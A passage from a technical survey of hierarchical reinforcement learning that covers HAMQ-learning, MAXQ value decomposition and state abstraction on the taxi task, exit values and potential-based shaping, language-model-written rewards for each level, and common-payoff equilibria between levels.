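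In most of these paired states, the program allows only one move. Skipping them leaves an SMDP whose states are the choice points, the pairs in which the machine is in a choice state. Parr and Russell proved that the optimal policy for this SMDP is hierarchically optimal, meaning it is the best policy for the original environment among all those the program allows. The result holds for any MDP and any HAM in which no machine calls itself, directly or indirectly. A machine with several callers must count as a separate machine for each caller.

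This resembles the basic theorem about options, but the programmer does not have to supply complete policies. In the maze, a standard planning method took 4,544 seconds on the original problem and 185 seconds on the reduced one. Building the reduced problem took another 866 seconds, but the total was still less than a quarter of the original time.

A learning agent can skip the construction. HAMQ-learning keeps a table with an entry for each choice at each pair of environment state and machine state. When the agent reaches its next choice point, k steps later, it updates the value of the previous choice by SMDP Q-learning, treating each pair as a single state. With suitable exploration and learning rates, HAMQ-learning converges with probability 1 to the optimal choice at every choice point. If one machine calls another before the agent acts, k is zero and the environment has not changed.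 Deep hierarchies contain many of these internal transitions. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines by Leveraging Internal Transitions* (Bai and Russell, 2017) proposed an algorithm that finds them automatically.

In the maze, HAMQ-learning took 270,000 iterations to reach a level that flat Q-learning reached after 9 million. Flat Q-learning had still not matched HAMQ-learning's final result after 20 million. Parr and Russell acknowledge that the speedup reflects the knowledge in the program, which here included hand-written ways of getting round obstacles. They also note that methods that carry rewards back over several steps would speed up both learners. The later programming language ALisp extended the idea of partial programs.

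### MAXQ subtasks and the taxi

In MAXQ the programmer states what each subtask should achieve instead of how to go about it. A subtask has three parts:

- a termination predicate, which divides all states into those where the subtask can run and those where it is over;
- a set of allowed actions, which may be primitive actions or other subtasks;
- a local reward for each state in which the subtask can end.

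A subtask's policy maximizes the task reward it collects while it runs, plus the local reward at the end. Unlike the reward for the worker in HIRO, this total includes the task's penalties for the subtask's own actions, but it excludes everything that happens after the subtask ends. In his experiments, Dietterich usually gave a local reward of 0 to final states he marked as goals and a fixed penalty, such as −100, to all the others.

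His main example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid with four special locations, R, G, B and Y. A passenger waits at one of them and wants to go to one of the four. The taxi can move north, south, east or west, pick the passenger up, or put them down. Every action gives a reward of −1, delivering the passenger gives an additional 20, and an illegal pickup or putdown gives −10. With 25 positions for the taxi, five for the passenger (including inside the taxi) and four destinations, the problem has 500 states.

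The task graph shows which subtasks can call which others:

| Subtask | Goal | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Passenger delivered | Get, Put |
| Get | Passenger in the taxi | Navigate to the passenger, Pickup |
| Put | Passenger delivered | Navigate to the destination, Putdown |
| Navigate(t) | Taxi at location t | North, South, East, West |

Both Get and Put call Navigate, each with its own target t. The graph cannot contain loops, so no subtask can call itself, even indirectly. A subtask normally runs until its own termination predicate is true. If a subtask higher up ends first, every subtask running below it stops too.

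### Splitting the value of a state

Let V(i, s) be the expected task reward from running subtask i from state s until it ends. Let Q(i, s, a) be the expected task reward within i if it first calls child a and then follows its policy to the end. The rewards in Q(i, s, a) fall into two groups, those that arrive while the child is running and those that arrive afterwards:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

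C is the completion function, the expected reward for completing the parent task once the child has finished. If P(s′, N | s, a) is the probability that child a ends in state s′ after N steps, then

C(i, s, a) = Σ P(s′, N | s, a) γᴺ V(i, s′)

The sum runs over all s′ and N. For a primitive action, V is its expected immediate reward. For a subtask, V(i, s) equals Q(i, s, a), where a is the child that the subtask's policy chooses. V(a, s) therefore splits again into the value of a's own child and another completion term, and the splitting continues until it reaches a primitive action.

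Suppose the taxi is one square south of R, where a passenger is waiting to go to B. The best policy takes one move to R, one pickup, seven moves to B and one putdown. These ten actions cost 10 and the delivery earns 20, so without discounting the state is worth 10. MAXQ stores this value in four pieces:

| Term | Rewards it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| V(North, s) | The move north | −1 |
| C(Navigate(R), s, North) | The rest of Navigate, which is already over | 0 |
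| C(Get, s, Navigate(R)) | The rest of Get, which is one pickup | −1 |
| C(Root, s, Get) | Seven moves, the putdown and the delivery | 20 − 8 = 12 |

The sum is −1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10.

Dietterich proved that the value of any policy that fits the hierarchy can be split in this way without error. The learning algorithm may still not find the best of these policies.

### Learning with MAXQ-0 and MAXQ-Q

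MAXQ-0 is the basic learning algorithm, for hierarchies in which all local rewards are zero. The agent starts it at the root, and it then runs itself on each subtask or action that it calls. For subtask or action i in state s, it works as follows:

1. If i is a primitive action, take it, observe the reward r, update V(i, s) ← (1 − α) V(i, s) + α r, and report that one step has passed.
2. Otherwise, choose a child a and run MAXQ-0 on it. This returns N, the number of steps the child took.
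3. Observe the new state s′ and update C(i, s, a) ← (1 − α) C(i, s, a) + α γᴺ V(i, s′).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from the new state until i ends, then report the total number of steps.

The agent stores V only for primitive actions. To obtain V(i, s′) for a subtask, it computes V(a, s′) + C(i, s′, a) for every child a and takes the largest value, which requires searching all the paths down to the primitive actions. This search can take a lot of computation in a large hierarchy.

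In the taxi task, suppose Navigate(R) has just ended with the taxi at R and only the pickup remains. Once Get has learned to choose the pickup, V(Get, s′) is −1, and the update moves C(Get, s, Navigate(R)) towards −1.

Local rewards make the algorithm more complicated. If the agent simply added them to the task reward, they would enter the values that parent subtasks use, and the agent would be solving a different task. MAXQ-Q therefore keeps two completion functions for each subtask. The inner one, C̃, includes the local reward R̃, and the subtask uses it to choose its actions. The outer one, C, contains only task rewards, and the parent uses it to judge what the subtask is worth. After child a has taken the agent from s to s′ in N steps, MAXQ-Q finds the action a\* that maximizes C̃(i, s′, a′) + V(a′, s′). It then moves both functions towards new targets:

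target for C̃(i, s, a) = γᴺ [ R̃(s′) + C̃(i, s′, a\*) + V(a\*, s′) ]

target for C(i, s, a) = γᴺ [ C(i, s′, a\*) + V(a\*, s′) ]

The second target uses a\* even if another action would earn more task reward, because the parent's estimate must reflect what the subtask will actually do. A badly chosen local reward can make a subtask behave badly, but it does not distort the parent's estimate of the result. The parent can learn to call a better child if one is available.

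### What MAXQ-Q converges to

Dietterich proved that both algorithms converge with probability 1 to a recursively optimal policy, where each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask's own rewards, given the policies of its children. This is a weaker guarantee than HAMQ-learning's, because the result may be worse than the best policy the hierarchy allows.

As with ordinary Q-learning, the theorem assumes values stored in tables, bounded rewards, suitable learning rates and endless exploration. It also assumes that each subtask's choices gradually settle on the highest-valued actions, and that the task either discounts future rewards or consists of episodes that every deterministic policy has some chance of finishing from any state.

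The agent must also break ties between equally good actions in a fixed order. Two policies can be equally good for a subtask but leave the agent in different states, which can affect the parent task. If the subtask kept switching between them, the parent's learning problem would keep changing.

The proof starts with the primitive actions, whose average rewards converge first, and works upwards. If the policies of a subtask's children converge, so do the probabilities of where each child ends and how long it takes, and the subtask then becomes an ordinary SMDP. The non-stationarity therefore disappears from the bottom up, and all levels can learn from the start.

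### What each subtask can ignore

Without further simplification, MAXQ makes the taxi problem larger. Flat Q-learning stores a value for each of six actions in 500 states, or 3,000 in total, whereas the MAXQ tables hold 14,000. State abstraction reduces this number by letting each subtask ignore the parts of the state that do not matter to it. In *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich gives five conditions under which this is safe:

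- **Subtask irrelevance.** A subtask can ignore variables that affect neither its rewards nor the variables it does use. Navigate does not need to know where the passenger is or wants to go, only the taxi's position and the target.
- **Leaf irrelevance.** A primitive action can ignore variables that do not affect its expected reward. Every move costs 1, so one number per direction is enough.
- **Result distribution irrelevance.** A parent can ignore variables that do not affect where a child ends. Get always ends with the taxi at the passenger's location, so the value of what follows does not depend on where the taxi started.
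- **Termination.** If a child's end always completes the parent task, the completion value is zero and needs no table. Put ends with the delivery, which also completes Root.
- **Shielding.** The agent needs no values for states in which it can never call the subtask, such as Put with no passenger in the taxi.

| Part of the hierarchy | Values without abstraction | Values with abstraction |
|---|---|---|
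| Four moves | 2,000 | 4 |
| Pickup and Putdown | 1,000 | 4 |
| Navigate | 8,000 | 400 |
| Get | 1,000 | 104 |
| Put | 1,000 | 104 |
| Root | 1,000 | 16 |
| Total | 14,000 | 632 |

These savings depend on splitting up the value function. The value of a state in the taxi task depends on the taxi's position, the passenger's location and the destination, so a flat learner cannot ignore any of them. In the sum −1 + 0 − 1 + 12, no single term depends on all three. The 12, for example, depends only on the passenger's location and the destination.

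MAXQ-Q still converges to a recursively optimal policy under the five conditions, as long as the agent's exploration ignores the same variables. Dayan and Hinton's information hiding had no convergence guarantee.

Discounting rules out some of these savings. With a discount factor below 1, the reward after Get is worth less if Get takes longer, so Root's estimate of that reward depends on the taxi's starting position.

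A penalty that depends on a variable hidden from a subtask also causes trouble. Dietterich considers a taxi that uses one unit of fuel per move and receives −20 if it runs out. Navigate should be able to ignore the fuel level because none of its actions can add fuel, but the penalty arrives during a move, and Navigate cannot consistently predict it without knowing the fuel level. Dietterich divides the task reward by hand, so that the moves keep their reward of −1 and Root, which decides when to refuel, receives the −20. He calls the problem of dividing the reward hierarchical credit assignment and leaves an automatic solution to later research.

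### Experiments against flat Q-learning

In a preprint of the same paper, Dietterich tested MAXQ-Q on a harder version of the taxi task, averaging over 100 runs. Each move goes sideways 20 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent of the time the passenger changes destination soon after pickup. MAXQ-Q did better than flat Q-learning at the start because the hierarchy prevents pointless actions, such as trying to put down a passenger who is not in the taxi. Without state abstraction, it then took longer to converge than flat Q-learning. With abstraction, it reached the best performance possible for a hierarchical policy after about 40,000 steps, roughly half as many as flat Q-learning needed to reach the same level.

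The flat learner eventually did better still. A strictly hierarchical policy is slow to respond when the passenger changes their mind. Dietterich therefore let the agent search the hierarchy again after every step and take the first action on the best path. As with interrupting options, this never lowers the value of any state if the stored values are correct. The values also have to be accurate in states that the hierarchical policy seldom visits, so he introduced the change gradually during training. Performance dipped for a while, then reached the optimum.

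In a second test, the agent had to travel between random squares of a ten-by-ten grid using 12 landmarks. Flat Q-learning needs 40,000 values for this task, while MAXQ with abstraction needs 6,171. With abstraction, MAXQ-Q converged about three times as fast as flat Q-learning, but without it, MAXQ-Q was much slower than flat Q-learning. Its final routes were slightly longer than those of flat Q-learning, even when it could interrupt its subtasks.

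In both of these tasks, breaking the problem into subtasks sped up convergence only when the subtasks could ignore part of the state. In a version of Parr's maze, however, MAXQ-Q learned about ten times faster than flat Q-learning even though its subtasks could ignore almost none of the state. MAXQ stored 52,043 values there, compared with fewer than 16,704 for flat Q-learning and 4,300 for Parr's HAM. MAXQ's hierarchy copied most of the hand-written strategies in the HAM, so the restrictions on behaviour probably account for much of the speedup. The comparison is imperfect because the two learners explored in different ways and Dietterich chose MAXQ's initial values carefully.

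The maze also showed that an agent can meet a subtask's own definition of success without making progress on the overall task. One subtask was to leave a hallway by entering an intersection. Unless the programmer specified a different intersection, the agent would learn to step back into the one it had just left, since that was the quickest way to finish. A HAM avoids this problem because it learns its choices from the task reward, and stepping back brings the agent no closer to the goal. HAMs can also express some instructions that MAXQ can't. A machine can take one step back and five to the side, but a MAXQ subtask has no internal counter, so Dietterich had to define the manoeuvre by how far the agent had moved.

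### Reusing subtasks

Get and Put can share Navigate because Navigate's values do not depend on which of them called it. What the agent learns about reaching R while fetching a passenger also applies when it delivers one there. Navigate stores 400 values in total. If a HAM left the same moves open, HAMQ-learning would need 1,600 entries for navigation on the way to a passenger, because its table has separate entries for every combination of taxi position, passenger location and destination. It would need another 400 for navigation with the passenger on board, because a machine with two callers counts as two machines.

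HAMQ-learning needs the extra entries because it takes account of everything that follows a choice. If the values for a subtask of leaving a room with two doors include the reward expected after the agent leaves, they depend on where the goal is, and the agent has to relearn them whenever the goal moves. If they include only the reward received on the way to a door, the agent can use the same policy for any goal, although it may sometimes choose the wrong door. Dietterich argues that faster learning justifies starting with subtask policies that don't depend on context, and that the agent can refine them later if it has to solve the same task many times.

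## When separate rewards still serve the whole task

Dietterich gives an example with two rooms joined by an upper and a lower door. A robot starts in the left room and has to reach a goal G in the right room. It can move north, south or east, and every move gives a reward of −1. The subtask Exit ends when the robot leaves the left room, and the subtask GotoGoal ends when it reaches G. The local reward is zero at both doors, so Exit learns to leave in as few moves as possible. Whether leaving by the wrong door matters depends on what lies behind each one.

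### The two-door maze

G is two moves from the square just beyond the upper door and six from the square just beyond the lower one. The exit values are therefore −2 and −6, and the upper door is the right choice whenever it is less than four moves further away than the lower door. Suppose the robot is five moves from the upper door and three from the lower.

| | Upper door | Lower door |
|---|---|---|
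| Reward during Exit | −5 | −3 |
| Exit value | −2 | −6 |
| Return for the whole task | −7 | −9 |

Exit takes the lower door because −3 is better than −5, and the robot reaches G in nine moves instead of seven. Each subtask's policy maximizes that subtask's own reward, so the overall policy is recursively optimal. It is not hierarchically optimal, because the hierarchy allows a better policy, in which Exit uses the upper door. Dietterich remarks that earlier researchers had not noticed this problem because their subtasks each had a single final state.

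Giving Exit a local reward of −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower one fixes this, because Exit then compares −7 with −9 and makes the right choice. But a programmer who knew these values would already have solved much of the task. Dietterich describes a 1995 method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses for the values, solves all the subtasks, computes new exit values from the solutions, and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but it has to solve the whole hierarchy again in each round, which is not always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy. A remedy that needs less computation is to define a few copies of a subtask that differ only in their local rewards, and let the parent learn which copy to call.

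### The condition on local rewards

The maze is a case of a general condition, which takes a few lines to derive. Suppose a subtask starts in state s, collects task rewards that add up to R, and ends in exit x. Let V(x) be the exit value and g(x) the local reward at that exit. Without discounting, a subtask policy π has two returns:

J(π) = E[ R + V(x) ], for the whole task

L(π) = E[ R + g(x) ], for the subtask

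If g(x) = V(x) + c, with the same constant c for every exit x that the subtask can reach, then L(π) = J(π) + c for every policy π that is certain to end. Both returns then rank these policies in the same order, so whichever of them is best for the subtask is also best for the whole task.

A subtask can go wrong, but does not always, when g and V differ by different amounts at two exits. In the maze, g exceeds V by 2 at the upper door and by 6 at the lower door. This mismatch is harmless wherever the upper door is nearer, or more than four moves further away. Relying on this is safe only if the rewards inside the subtask are known. To work for any such rewards, a local reward must match the exit values up to a constant.

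Now suppose the match is imperfect, and g(x) differs from V(x) + c by at most e at every exit. L(π) then differs from J(π) + c by at most e for every policy. Let π\* be the best policy for the whole task and π̂ the one the subtask learns, which is the best for L. Then

J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) − c − e ≥ L(π\*) − c − e ≥ J(π\*) − 2e

The middle step holds because no policy has a higher L than π̂. Each call of the subtask therefore loses at most 2e. In the maze, c = 4 makes the error 2 at both doors, so the bound is 4. The robot loses exactly 4 if both doors are equally far away and it breaks the tie in favour of the lower one.

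If the parent always calls the correct subtask, n calls lose at most 2en in total, which is small only if n is small. In another version of the maze, Dietterich adds a move west and lets the right room's subtask end successfully either at G or on leaving the room, just as the left room's subtask ends on leaving. A door is nearer than G from most squares in the right room, so the robot goes back to the left room. The left room's subtask then sends it to the right room again, and the cycle repeats forever. Each call wastes only a few moves, but the number of calls has no limit. Counting only G as success in the right room fixes the problem, though Dietterich warns that such mistakes are easy to make and hard to avoid in complex tasks.

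With discounting, even a constant error in the exit reward can change which policy is best. Suppose the only exit is worth 5 and γ is 0.9. Leaving at once takes one step and is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A detour takes two steps and earns 1 on the first, so it is worth 1 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05. If the local reward is 15 instead of 5, leaving at once is worth 13.5 and the detour 13.15. Leaving at once is now better because the extra 10 is discounted less when it arrives sooner. With discounting, the local reward should therefore equal the exit value, unless every policy takes the same time.

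Exit learned only from the task reward and still chose the wrong door, because its return stopped at the door. This amounts to setting g to zero at every exit. Giving each level the same reward signal is therefore not enough to give them the same return. The low level's return must also include the rewards that arrive after its part is over, or an estimate of them. HiPER adds such an estimate on the last turn of each subgoal. Reward hiding in a feudal hierarchy also removes R from the worker's return, so the manager has to choose commands whose execution is good for the task.

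### Passing exit values from parent to child

A subtask can also learn its exit values instead of receiving them from a programmer. ALisp, the language that extended HAM's partial programs, splits the value of a choice into three parts:

Q(ω, u) = Q_r(ω, u) + Q_c(ω, u) + Q_e(ω, u)

Here ω combines the state of the environment with the state of the program, and u is a choice. Q_r is the expected reward while u is being carried out, Q_c is the expected reward from then until the current subroutine ends, and Q_e is the expected reward after that. MAXQ has only Q_r and Q_c. With Q_e included, an agent that maximizes the sum is hierarchically optimal.

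The drawback, as with HAMQ-learning, is that Q_e covers the whole future, so learning it directly gives up most of the savings from state abstraction. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, found a way to keep the third part without storing it. Each subroutine learns only where it is likely to end, as a probability P_e(ω′ | ω, u) for every exit state ω′. The parent already has values for those states, because it has to make its own choices there. When the parent calls the child, it passes these values down, and the child computes

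Q_e(ω, u) = Σ P_e(ω′ | ω, u) V(ω′)

The sum runs over the exit states. V(ω′) includes the parent's own exit value, which came from the grandparent in the same way, so the values reach the bottom of the hierarchy one call at a time. The child acts as if it had a local reward equal to its exit value, and the agent updates that reward as the parent learns.

The child often doesn't need most of the information available to the parent. If the exit state does not depend on the child's choices, Q_e is the same for all of them and does not affect which is best. Navigation meets this unique-exit condition because it always ends with the taxi at its target and everything else unchanged. Choosing a passenger does not meet it, because the choice determines where the taxi will be afterwards. The condition is easily broken in practice. If the taxi has a fuel gauge, for instance, different routes leave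 it with different amounts of fuel.

Additive irrelevance is the more general principle. If Q(ω, u) = Q₁(ω, u) + Q₂(ω), the second term is the same for every choice u, so the agent can maximize Q₁ alone. Marthi and colleagues add traffic to the taxi task, with a toll on every fare when traffic is heavy. As long as traffic changes only between fares and at random, the choice of passenger doesn't affect it. Future tolls add the same amount to the value of every choice, so the subroutine can leave them out. A child subroutine needs exit values only for things that it can change and that matter to its parent.

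If traffic changes at every time step, a long trip also changes the traffic that the taxi will meet next. The subroutine still needs to predict only when and where it will end, provided that the parent passes down exit values already averaged over the likely traffic at each time. Marthi and colleagues call this time and place a separator, because the subroutine's choices affect the traffic only through them. The method fails if the map also has cliffs that end the episode. The taxi may then take a dangerous shortcut only when tolls are about to rise, so the time and place of the exit depend on the present traffic. Marthi and colleagues offer only an approximation for such cases.

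They tested the scheme on a six-by-six grid with two passengers who pay different fares. The recursively optimal learner settled on a slightly worse policy than the two hierarchically optimal ones. It counted the fare but ignored the long drive back, so it was too willing to accept high-paying passengers with remote destinations. The learner that passed exit values down was slightly faster than the one that learned Q_e directly, even without state abstraction.

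When traffic changed between fares, the learner without additive irrelevance learned to navigate but struggled to learn reliably which passenger to choose. With additive irrelevance, it learned as fast as it had without traffic. The separator also made learning much faster when traffic changed at every step. These gains depend on a person telling the agent which variables each subroutine can affect. The small loss from recursive optimality is specific to this task, where the taxi is never very far from its next passenger.

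### Discounting by steps or by decisions

Marthi and colleagues leave out discounting. In tasks with a discount factor, two levels can receive the same rewards, count them to the end, and still disagree because they discount differently. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that an agent can reach a state worth 1 either through a single option that takes ten steps or through a sequence of two options that take two steps each.

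| | One ten-step option | Two two-step options |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted per step | 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 | 0.9⁴ = 0.66 |
| Discounted per decision | 0.9¹ = 0.90 | 0.9² = 0.81 |

The two short options are nearly twice as good as the long one when rewards are discounted by steps, but worse when they are discounted by decisions. If the task's return is discounted by steps, a high-level policy that discounts by decisions will therefore choose the long option and get a lower return. A designer can make this mistake without noticing by treating each high-level choice as one step of an ordinary MDP.

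Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues (2019), in *Per-Decision Option Discounting*, argue for deliberately discounting once per decision instead of once per step. They point out that designers often train with a discount factor that gives a much shorter horizon than the one they care about, because high discount factors make learning slow. With γ = 0.9, an agent that discounts at every step prefers a reward of 1 after five steps (0.59 when discounted) to a reward of 2 after 15 (0.41). Giving it an option that leads straight to each reward doesn't change this preference. If it discounts once per decision, the two options are worth 0.9 and 1.8, and it chooses the larger reward.

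One method uses separate discount factors for the rewards within an option, for the time the option takes and for each decision. Setting the discount factor for time to 1 stops the random length of an option from adding noise to the estimated value of what follows. This can make the estimates more reliable, but it biases them relative to the original return. In theory, a suitable discount for each decision removes the bias, but the right value depends on the option and its start and end states, and an agent is unlikely to know it exactly.

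Whether this aligns the levels or puts them in conflict depends on what the designer wants. If γ represents a real reason to prefer earlier rewards, such as a chance at each step that the task will be cut short, the high level should discount by steps. If γ is only meant to make training easier, discounting by decisions may bring the agent closer to the true goal.

### Potential-based shaping

Exit values make local rewards safe at the end of a subtask, but a low-level policy also needs guidance along the way. Reward shaping means adding an extra reward F to the task reward to speed up learning. An arbitrary extra reward can distract the agent. For example, if it receives a bonus whenever it enters a hallway, it may keep stepping in and out. Ng, Harada and Russell found a form that avoids this in 1999. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the extra reward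 for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out why this works. When the extra rewards over n steps are discounted and added up, each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure. Everything cancels except the two ends:

total extra reward = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

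If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. Shaping then lowers every policy's return by the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the best policies stay the best. An agent can't keep accumulating shaping reward by going round a loop. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If an extra reward that depends only on the transition must preserve the best policies whatever the environment's dynamics and task rewards, it must have this form, apart from a rescaling of the task reward.

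When the process ends, the first term remains. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, note that the best policy can change if episodes end in states with different potentials. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero in every final state. For a subtask inside a hierarchy, the leftover term can be useful. If the subtask starts in s and ends in exit x after k steps, its shaped return is

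R + γᵏΦ(x) − Φ(s)

Φ(s) is the same for every policy that starts in s, so the potential at the exit acts as the local reward g(x). If this potential is zero at every exit, the subtask's own best policy stays the same, even where it chooses the wrong door. Setting the potential to the exit value instead makes the subtask maximize the return of the whole task, with or without discounting.

The potentials inside the room then affect only how fast the agent learns the subtask. In the two-door maze, let Φ be the best return still possible from each square. When the robot is five moves from the upper door and three from the lower, its square has potential −7. A move towards the upper door leads to a square with potential −6 and gives a shaped reward of −1 − 6 + 7 = 0. A move towards the lower door, and away from the upper, leads to a square with potential −8 and gives −1 − 8 + 7 = −2. This reward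 of −2 immediately penalizes the robot for the two moves it would eventually waste by using the lower door.

Nobody has such perfect potentials before solving the task, but a higher level can supply approximate ones. Cipollone and colleagues use a stack of models of the same environment, each coarser than the one below. In a building, for example, the coarse model might record only which room the agent is in. The agent solves the coarsest model first. The value of each coarse state becomes the potential of every detailed state within it when the agent learns the next model down.

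They deliberately keep the potentials at the end of an episode. If these were zero, every episode that failed to reach the goal would have the same total return, however close the agent came. Keeping them can change the best policy, so the agent learns two policies from the same experience. One learns from the shaped reward and chooses the actions, and the other learns from the original reward alone. If the learning algorithm can learn from actions chosen by another policy, the second converges to the best policy for the original task, and the quality of the coarse model affects only the speed of the search.

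When Q-values are stored in a table, potential-based shaping is equivalent to choosing their starting values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a Q-learner that receives the shaping rewards with one that does not but has the potential Φ(s) added to its initial Q-values. Given the same experience, the two make identical updates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state, as they do under the most common exploration rules. A poor potential therefore harms learning in the same way as poor starting values. If the values start too low, reaching the goal for the first time can take time exponential in the number of states and actions. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the equivalence holds for neural networks.

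The potentials in a hierarchy change while the high level is learning, and Bahrpeyma describes an extension by Devlin and Kudenko that allows for this. The extra reward becomes γΦ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s), where each state's potential is the one that applied when the agent arrived at s′ or left s, and the terms still cancel. The environment and the task reward must stay the same, and the potentials must be bounded or fixed at the end of the episode. Methods that replay old experience must be careful about which version of the potential they use.

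These guarantees apply to rewards added to the task reward. They do not cover a worker in HIRO, which receives a distance reward in place of the task reward. Shaping also does not help teach a skill that the present task does not need, since it leaves the best policy unchanged.

### Reward-respecting subtasks

Reward-respecting subtasks make a deliberate compromise by adding a stopping bonus to the task reward and the exit value. Sutton and colleagues define the bonus through the features of a state, which are numbers that describe it. The agent estimates the value of a state as a weighted sum of its features, v(s) = Σ wᵢxᵢ(s). For the subtask of attaining feature i, the reward for stopping in s is

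z(s) = v(s) + (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ) xᵢ(s)

The bonus weight w̄ᵢ is one of the highest values that wᵢ takes over time, so the subtask treats the feature as if it were as valuable as it ever gets. The option stops when z(s) is at least as high as the estimated value of continuing.

The designer can limit the conflict between the subtask and the task by keeping the bonus small. If the bonus lies between 0 and b at every stopping state, the subtask's return exceeds the task return by between 0 and b for every policy. By the same argument that gave the bound of 2e, an option that is best for the subtask then gives up at most b of task return, provided that the value estimates are right. The bound also holds with discounting, because it only makes the bonus smaller.

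In Sutton and colleagues' view, a feature is worth a subtask only if its weight changes. If the weight never changed, the agent could learn its value once and would have nothing left to plan. When the weight does change, the option prepares the agent for the times when the feature is valuable. At other times the option may be a poor choice, and the planner doesn't have to use it. MAXQ uses local rewards differently, since each of its subtasks is a necessary part of a fixed task.

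In the two rooms with a field of penalties, planning stayed fast when the weight on the hallway rose from 1 to 10. With a weight of 0.1, the option nearly solved the main task by itself, and planning was fastest at first but slower later. In a larger grid of four rooms, where moves don't always go as intended, the models of reward-respecting options were more useful for planning than those of eigenoptions, shortest-path options or options from the option-critic. Options from the option-critic also learn from the task reward, so respecting that reward is not enough to make an option useful.

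### Rewards for how a subtask is done

Sometimes the task reward omits something people want. A household robot might bring the right objects to the sink but carry the eggs past an obstacle that it should avoid. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, let people describe these preferences in words and use a language model to turn them into rewards for each level. The high level's extra reward depends on the state, the option it chooses and the previous option, so it can favour a certain order of subtasks. The low level's extra reward depends on the state, the action and the current option, so it can penalize an action during one subtask and allow it during another. They add each extra reward to the level's existing reward, which is the task reward for the high level and a reward for completing the subtask for the low level.

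Their method, L2HR, gives the language model GPT-4o a description of the task, the relevant parts of the environment's code, the lists of options and actions, and the person's wishes. The model writes eight candidate reward functions as short programs. L2HR discards those that do not run, trains a low-level policy on each of the others, and keeps the policies that still complete their subtasks. It then does the same for the high level and keeps the policies that still earn enough task reward. L2HR relies on these checks instead of a proof that the extra rewards leave the task intact.

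Qian and colleagues tested three simulated tasks. In Rescue World, the agent should deliver all supplies of one type before starting on the next, and avoid danger zones while carrying them. In iTHOR, a simulated home, it should alternate between apples and eggs and avoid a stool while handling eggs. In Kitchen, where the low-level policies were fixed, it should chop the ingredients for a salad in a given order. The main comparison was with a flat reward. The same model wrote this reward from the same wishes, but it could depend only on the state and the primitive action. The agents had two levels in both cases. The table shows how many of the policies that completed the task also achieved the highest possible combined score for the task and the wishes.

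| Task | No extra reward | Flat reward | Reward for each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | 0% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| iTHOR | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen | 0% | 10.0% | 92.9% |

The percentages are based on at most 24 candidates for each method and task, and fewer after filtering. Thirty people also watched videos from two of the tasks and rated from 1 to 5 how well the agent followed the instructions, without knowing which method had produced each video. For the order of deliveries in Rescue World, policies with a reward for each level averaged 4.76 and those with a flat reward averaged 2.42. For the chopping order in Kitchen, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70. The two kinds of policy received similar ratings for avoiding danger zones, since the agent's state already showed whether it was carrying something.

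Qian and colleagues prove that rewards for each level can express wishes that a flat reward cannot, but the proof depends on what the state contains. In Rescue World and iTHOR, the state did not record which item the agent had delivered last, so the language model writing the flat reward often referred to variables that did not exist or guessed the item from the agent's position. A flat reward could express the same wishes if the designer added the last delivery and the current subtask to the state. Kitchen is better evidence for the hierarchy, because a flat reward there could in principle express the chopping order. To write one, the language model had to work out from coordinates which ingredient the agent was chopping, and only one flat candidate got this right. With a reward for each level, the model could refer to "chop onion" directly.

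## Whether a shared reward is enough to keep the levels aligned

If every level has the same return, with the same rewards and discounting, and that return includes rewards that arrive after a subtask ends, the levels' objectives don't conflict. The levels can still settle on a poor combination of policies, because each one learns what is best given how the others currently behave.

### A game with common payoffs

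Levels that share a reward are like players in a common-payoff game, where all players receive the same payoff in every outcome. Suppose a high-level policy unlocks one of two doors and a low-level policy walks to one of them. The left door leads to a reward of 5 and the right door to 10, but a locked door gives no reward.

| | Low level goes left | Low level goes right |
|---|---|---|
| High level unlocks left | 5 | 0 |
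| High level unlocks right | 0 | 10 |

The best joint policy uses the right door, but the levels may have settled on the left one. If only one level then switches to the right door, the return drops from 5 to 0. A combination of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only its own policy. This game has one equilibrium at each door.

Every joint optimum of a common-payoff game is an equilibrium, because a change that helped one player would raise the common payoff above its maximum. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) proves this and shows that an equilibrium need not be optimal. In its counterexample, two players each choose 0 or 1. The common payoff is K if both choose 1, zero if both choose 0, and negative if only one chooses 1. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium however large K is, so an equilibrium can fall short of the optimum by any amount.

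Learning can lead to the worse equilibrium. Suppose the low level can't see which door is unlocked. The high level unlocks the right door with probability p, and the low level goes right with probability q. The expected return is

5(1 − p)(1 − q) + 10pq

Raising p changes the expected reward at the rate 15q − 5, so the high level gains from unlocking the right door more often only if q is above 1/3. By symmetry, the low level gains from going right more often only if p is above 1/3. If both levels start at 1/2, they learn to use the right door. If both start at 0.3, perhaps because an earlier task lay behind the left door, every gradient step moves them further towards the left. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* proves more generally that if each player has its own parameters, every strict Nash equilibrium, where a change by any one player alone lowers the payoff, is a local optimum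 for gradient learning.

A single learner that chose for both levels at once would compare all four combinations and find the 10. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that players with identical rewards have identical Q-functions over their joint choices, so single-agent algorithms carry over. However, the number of joint choices is the number of choices at one level multiplied by the number at the other, and a hierarchy is meant to avoid searching that many combinations.

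### When the levels reach the joint optimum

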